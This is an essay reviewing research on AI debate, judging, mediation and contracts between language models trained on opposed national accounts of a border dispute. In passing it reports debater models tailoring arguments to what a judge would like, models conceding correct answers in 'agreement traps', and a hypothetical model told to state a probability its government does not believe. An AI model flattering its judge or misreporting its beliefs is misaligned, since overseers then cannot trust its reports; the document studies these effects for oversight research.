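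People seem to react less to an AI's stated nationality. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate OpenAI's GPT-4o for three rounds, introducing it to some as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". It argued against each participant's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Before the conversation, participants had less faith in the Chinese-labelled AI's good intentions and integrity. They still moved about 10 points toward the AI's position on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the labels.

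The sample was large enough that a difference of more than about 0.28 standard deviations is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a smaller one. The experiment also had no Chinese participants, and neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the label might matter more if the AI argued for something that would benefit its own country, as in a debate about Taiwan.

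In another experiment with people, however, short messages portraying ChatGPT as biased toward the other party reduced its success in correcting beliefs by 28 percent (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*). People may accept an argument from a foreign AI until they have a specific reason to suspect it of slanting the answer. The comparison with models is rough because Germani and Spitale tested single statements with human authors rather than conversations.

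### What a debate between opposed corpora would have to measure

A proper experiment could train one copy of a model on northern accounts of certain events and another on southern accounts of the same events. A third copy, trained on an equal mixture of the two, would show how much the model changes with further training regardless of which side the text favors. The training text and the debate should all be in one language. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether the corpus or the language had caused a disagreement.

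The researchers should repeat the training several times and check that it hasn't damaged the copies' general abilities. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, one of the most heavily trained versions lost about ten percentage points on a standard test of knowledge and problem solving. A copy that has become worse at following an argument might seem resistant to persuasion for that reason alone.

Before the debate, each copy should state its probability that the north crossed first, and how probable particular documents would be if that claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the northern-trained copy starts at 0.1 and considers a southern dispatch twice as likely if the north crossed first as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, reading the dispatch should raise its probability to about 0.18. If its probability jumps to 0.5 when its opponent presents the dispatch, something other than the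 document has influenced it, perhaps the opponent's confidence. If its probability stays at 0.1, inertia or a rule from post-training may be preventing the update, though 0.1 would be correct if the copy had considered the dispatch equally likely either way.

The copies should write their own arguments during the debate. The researchers should record separately whether a copy accepts an argument, whether it changes sides, and what probabilities it states privately, because a copy can accept an argument for a conclusion it already held. They also need to ask the same questions of copies that haven't debated, because Qian notes that a model's answer can change simply when it is asked again. Sealed monologues, in which each copy writes without seeing its opponent's messages, would show where it drifts by itself. If the northern-trained copy moves toward the southern account only when it can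 read its opponent's messages, the debate probably caused the change.

To find out why a message worked, the researchers could show each copy the same document with a northern label, a southern label or no label. They could also give each copy northern and southern reasons for the same claim, as in the encyclopedia experiment. If a copy rejects a document only when it has the southern label, it is rejecting the document because of its source. If it rejects the southern reasons even without a label, the copies differ in which reasons they accept, and vouching for the source won't help.

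Before the debate, the researchers could also tell each copy which corpus the other learned from. This would test the claim that a corpus is only information.

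## Whether judges, mediators or bargaining can produce agreement

Suppose two models have debated the border crossing and read each other's documents, but one still puts the chance that the northern army crossed first at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. A judge could decide between them, a mediator could help them agree on a joint text, or they could bargain over terms.

### Judges who hold opposed beliefs

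A judge may have strong opinions too. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked all 121 claims against scientific papers. Each judge gave an answer, followed three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, one on each side, and then answered again. The judges could question the debaters, who had reference sources to cite. In other sessions, a single copy argued for one side, which was the right one about half the time. Researchers call this one-sided version *consultancy*. (A similar test on climate claims used only AI judges.)

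| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. But when a single adviser argued for a wrong answer, only 39.5 percent of the mainstream judges who had started with the right answer kept it.

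This is a weaker test of opposed priors than it seems, because the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start. Their general views on COVID-19 evidently had little effect on how often they were right about these claims. Better accuracy also does not mean that the groups came to agree. If their errors were unrelated, a mainstream judge and a skeptical one would have given the same answer about 53 percent of the time before the debates and 58 percent afterwards.

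In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which a false general belief leads to specific errors. For example, someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. About half of the 507 participants started with the false general belief on their topic. Among those who judged a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among those who heard a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group happened to start below the 50 percent that guessing would give, which may exaggerate its gain.

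Combining individual judgments by majority vote helped more than discussion did. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 43.1 percent before the debates to 62.5 percent after them, while people who discussed a debate with one another after reading it became no more accurate.

The AI judges' results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, so they had fewer errors to correct.

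In a test more relevant to opposed corpora, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. After reading the debates, Claude judges with the true belief improved from 91.4 to 93.4 percent, while those with the false belief fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent, so the same arguments moved them slightly further apart. In contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when told to hold the false belief. However, a judge that keeps the false belief may just be following its instructions.

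*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In its experiments on programming problems and logic puzzles, one model proposed a solution, another could criticize it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. The explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a judge may gain most from one good objection that it can check.

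In the border dispute, the two models may disagree about whether a southern archivist was honest, and a judge would have trouble checking this.

### Sincere debaters and slanted judges

Researchers who propose debate as a way to supervise AI systems usually assume that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A model that learned a false national account isn't lying when it defends that account, so it may argue as well as an opponent whose account is true.

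Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested how much a model's own opinion affects its persuasiveness. They asked four models 300 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own answer. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the debater's opinion, it rated those against that opinion as clearer and more relevant.

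The judge's own opinions may explain part of the advantage. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, Haiku chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, no matter which models argued for it. If the debaters and the judge have similar leanings, a model that defends its own opinion will usually be defending the judge's too. Two national models would each argue for what they had learned, and the one closer to the judge's view would seem more persuasive.

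Debaters may also adjust to the judge. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's opinion, the model often chose to defend the side the judge would like. If a northern-trained model is told that a southern official will decide, its arguments may reveal less about the northern account than an experimenter expects. Speaking order also matters. When debaters took turns, Haiku favored whichever one spoke second.

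Models from a third country are not an obvious solution, because the French model Mistral has its own slants and a judge's position can change with the language used. One model also cannot easily certify another as neutral. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models check the same answers for cultural bias. Meta's Llama rated 11 percent of them unbiased, and the Chinese model GLM-4 rated 99 percent unbiased.

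A mixed panel may be better than a single judge. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion among seven judges running on a mix of models raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while discussion among seven copies of Claude didn't help. The copies of Claude abandoned correct minority answers more often than wrong ones, whereas the mixed panels abandoned wrong ones more often. But all of the models were American, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the judges' countries were in dispute. If two northern and two southern judges each vote for their own side, a fifth judge from elsewhere decides every case.

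The parties could at least screen that judge with invented border incidents. They could present each incident in both languages and with the countries' names swapped, then reject the judge if its verdict on the same conduct depends on the names or the language. Passing wouldn't prove that the judge is neutral about the actual dispute, because it may already have learned one side's account of it.

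### Negotiating over values

A mediator tries to find a position both parties can accept. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, built such a procedure for questions about values. They fine-tuned separate agents for eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iraq, on synthetic answers based on each country's responses to the World Values Survey. The agents therefore had different training, although it came from opinion surveys and not from a national press. Two agents negotiate as follows:

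1. Each agent proposes a few guidelines that express its country's core values on the question, and gives them equal weight.
2. A program scores each agent's guidelines against the other's. It then finds weights that form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither agent could improve its own score by changing only its own weights.
3. Each agent looks at the other's current weights, drafts new guidelines and selects the one that would score best against them.
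4. If the new guideline improves the agent's score, the agent adds it to its set, and the program recalculates the weights.
5. The negotiation ends when neither agent can find an improvement.

The score rewards a guideline for staying close to the agent's original position (consistency), for being close to the other agent's guidelines (acceptance) and for differing from the agent's own earlier proposals (novelty):

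$$U = \alpha \cdot \text{consistency} + \beta \cdot \text{acceptance} + \gamma \cdot \text{novelty}.$$

Zhang and colleagues weight consistency, acceptance and novelty in the ratio 5:5:2. For example, a guideline that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on these measures has a weighted average of about 0.52. The agent would prefer a compromise that scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, because its average is about 0.59. In one negotiation between an English-speaking and an African-Islamic agent, both ended up weighting respect for sovereignty at about 0.6, and human rights remained as a secondary value.

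One measure of success was how much negotiation narrowed the gap between the probabilities that the two agents gave to each other's text. The average score was 84 percent, compared with about 40 percent for ordinary debate. (The published formula gives the share of the gap that *remains*, but Zhang and colleagues treat a high score as good, so the formula is probably misstated.) The other measure was the share of ten basic values that an agent's answer still expressed in the same way at the end. That averaged 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for debate, so even the negotiated agreements changed more than four values in ten on average.

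Ordinary debate between the American and Thai agents moved toward the American position, while negotiation produced results about equally far from both starting points. Meeting in the middle is a reasonable aim for a compromise about values, but a factual dispute over whether the north or the south crossed first has no halfway answer. The scores also depend on a program that measures how similar two texts are, and such programs can rate two sentences as close when they differ by one word and contradict each other.

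Tan and colleagues use a simpler method, which they call "seeking common ground while reserving differences". Their five agents are personas run on a single model, such as a Dutch urban planner and a Jordanian caterer. Each answers a question about food, festivals or manners from its own background. It then reads the other answers and revises its own, looking for shared content and turning cultural details into general principles. Another model call combines the five revised answers into one.

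A final answer passes if judges find no cultural bias in it. With GPT-4o in English, a panel of judges with cultural personas passed 86 percent of the answers, compared with 69 percent when the model answered directly. The average pass rate across the eight single-model judges rose from 48 to 58 percent. In a separate test, adding a third round lowered the pass rate, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful detail.

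An answer about festival food can include everyone's dishes, but in the border dispute the same method would probably produce a joint text that left out which side crossed first.

### Agreeing on a rule or on the point in dispute

Separately trained models can make more progress when they share a standard. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) tested all 21 pairings of seven open models on about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models had to determine whether a character's behavior followed local custom, broke it or did neither. Each model answered, commented on the other's answer and then gave a final answer. If they still disagreed, a larger model decided.

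Some of these pairs matched an American model with a Chinese one, but they did not debate anything their countries dispute. Alone, Meta's Llama 3 was right 64 percent of the time and 01.AI's Yi was right 71 percent of the time. Their debates produced the right answer 75 percent of the time. Across all pairs, both models were right on 30 percent of the stories before debating and on 64 percent afterwards. The larger model's decisions brought the final accuracy to 76 percent, but it scored 79 percent answering alone.

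Before any debate, the researchers gave the models the relevant custom as a written rule. This alone raised the seven models' average accuracy from about 49 to 67 percent, roughly twice the improvement that debate and the larger model later added. Two national models might likewise gain more from first agreeing on what counts as starting a war than from several rounds of argument about who started it. But in a national dispute, nobody can simply give them the rule, because each country may prefer a definition that favors its own case.

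In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have pairs of models look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. They paired two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The models were trained separately, but no American model faced a Chinese one. In each turn, each model reads the other's argument, identifies the crux, reconsiders its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when the models agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

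The measure of success was the weaker model's accuracy on 620 hard exam questions that only one member of the pair had initially answered correctly. Accuracy averaged 62.1 percent after the search for a crux, compared with 49.2 percent after a debate in which neither side could concede. It was 57.0 percent when the judge received two independent opinions without any exchange. But always accepting the stronger model's first answer would have produced 64.6 percent. A stronger judge did slightly better with ordinary debate than with the search for a crux.

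The pairs agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their agreement. More than a third of the agreements must therefore have been wrong, even though one model had begun with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps". On the hardest exam, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on a wrong answer more often than on the right one. GPT-4o changed its answer readily, and about 36 percent of all its moves were from a right answer to a wrong one.

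For opposed national models, finding the crux of their disagreement may be more useful than reaching agreement. The two might find that they read a captured order the same way and differ only over whether the southern ministry forged the date on it. A laboratory could then test the paper and ink. If they differ over whether to trust the ministry at all, an investigator at least knows to look into its past conduct. The method assumes both models are trying to find the right answer, so it can't help much if one must defend an official position.

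### Statements that both sides can sign

Language models can also draft joint statements for people who disagree. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained one to do this for small groups in Britain. Participants first wrote their views on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model then drafted 16 statements, and a second model predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each draft. A program chose the draft with the best predicted result for the group.

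More than 65 percent of the time, participants preferred these statements to the best opinion written by a group member. When the researchers secretly left someone's opinion out, that person was more likely to disagree with the result, which suggests that the statements weren't just too bland to reject. The researchers measured approval of the statements, not whether anyone's opinion had changed.

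The choice of draft depends on what "best for the group" means. Suppose the southern side would rate its approval of one draft at 0.9 and the northern side at 0.3, while both would rate another draft at 0.55. The first draft has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. Two governments that can each refuse to sign should choose the draft with the higher minimum. Bakker and colleagues tried both rules with their British groups and found no reliable difference in approval.

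### A contract that uses the disagreement

A contract can make use of the parties' disagreement as well as their common ground. Suppose the two countries have to divide a fund of 1, and a commission is about to open a sealed archive that will show which army crossed first. The southern-trained model gives a probability of 0.9 that the north crossed first, and the northern-trained model gives 0.1. An equal division would give each side 0.5. They could instead agree that the south gets the whole fund if the archive shows that the north crossed first, and the north gets it otherwise. Each side's expected share would then be 0.9 by its own model's estimate.

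The southern-trained model assigns a probability of 0.9 to winning, and the northern-trained model assigns 0.9 to the opposite result, so each values this clause at 0.9. Both rate it above an equal division, and neither has changed its estimate.

In general, if one side puts the probability of the event at p and the other at q, their valuations add up to

$$p + (1-q) = 1 + (p-q).$$

The apparent gain from the clause therefore equals the gap between their beliefs. If a debate first brings them to 0.7 and 0.3, the clause is worth only 0.7 to each. If both reach 0.5, it is worth no more than an equal division. Successful persuasion removes the reason for this kind of bargain. Aumann's agents could never both expect to gain from it once their probabilities were common knowledge.

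The fund still pays out only 1, so the two sides can't both receive the 0.9 that each expects. The clause gets them to accept a procedure for dividing the money, but it doesn't make them richer on average, and the side that loses may well regret signing.

### Wording, enforcement and instructions

Both sides must be able to tell which result occurred. If the clause pays out when an archive shows that the north "started the war", the south may point to the crossing and the north to an earlier southern raid, and both will claim the whole fund. Vague wording helps two sides sign a joint statement, but in a contract like this it only postpones the argument. The clause should name a document, a date and the person who will read the document.

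Both sides also have to trust the commission. If each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of reporting the truth, the clause's value to each falls from 0.9 to 0.74. If each thinks the report is no better than a coin toss, the clause is worth 0.5 and they gain nothing from it. Two sides that each suspect the commission of favoring the other will prefer the equal division. They therefore again have to find a judge they both accept, although this judge only has to read an archive, not decide who was to blame.

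Enforcement matters most when there is no fund to divide and the loser has to pay. Suppose each side promises to pay the other 0.5 if it loses, and each believes it has a 0.9 chance of winning. Each then expects to gain 0.4 if the other is sure to pay. A side that intends to keep its own promise but expects the other to pay only one time in ten should refuse, because its expected gain falls slightly below zero. Depositing the money with a third party before the archive opens removes this risk, as long as neither state can seize it.

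The state that sponsors a model may also give it instructions. A government could forbid its model to sign anything that treats the official account as uncertain, even on favorable terms. It could also require the model to report a probability that nobody in the government believes. Suppose the northern-trained model reports 0.1 in public, while its government privately thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the north crossed first. The clause is then worth only 0.4 to the government, which will reject terms that look excellent at the reported probability. A refusal doesn't prove that the reported belief is insincere, because the government may only want to avoid admitting doubt in public. Accepting the clause would be better evidence of confidence than any argument the model produced in the debate, as long as the state stands to lose the money.
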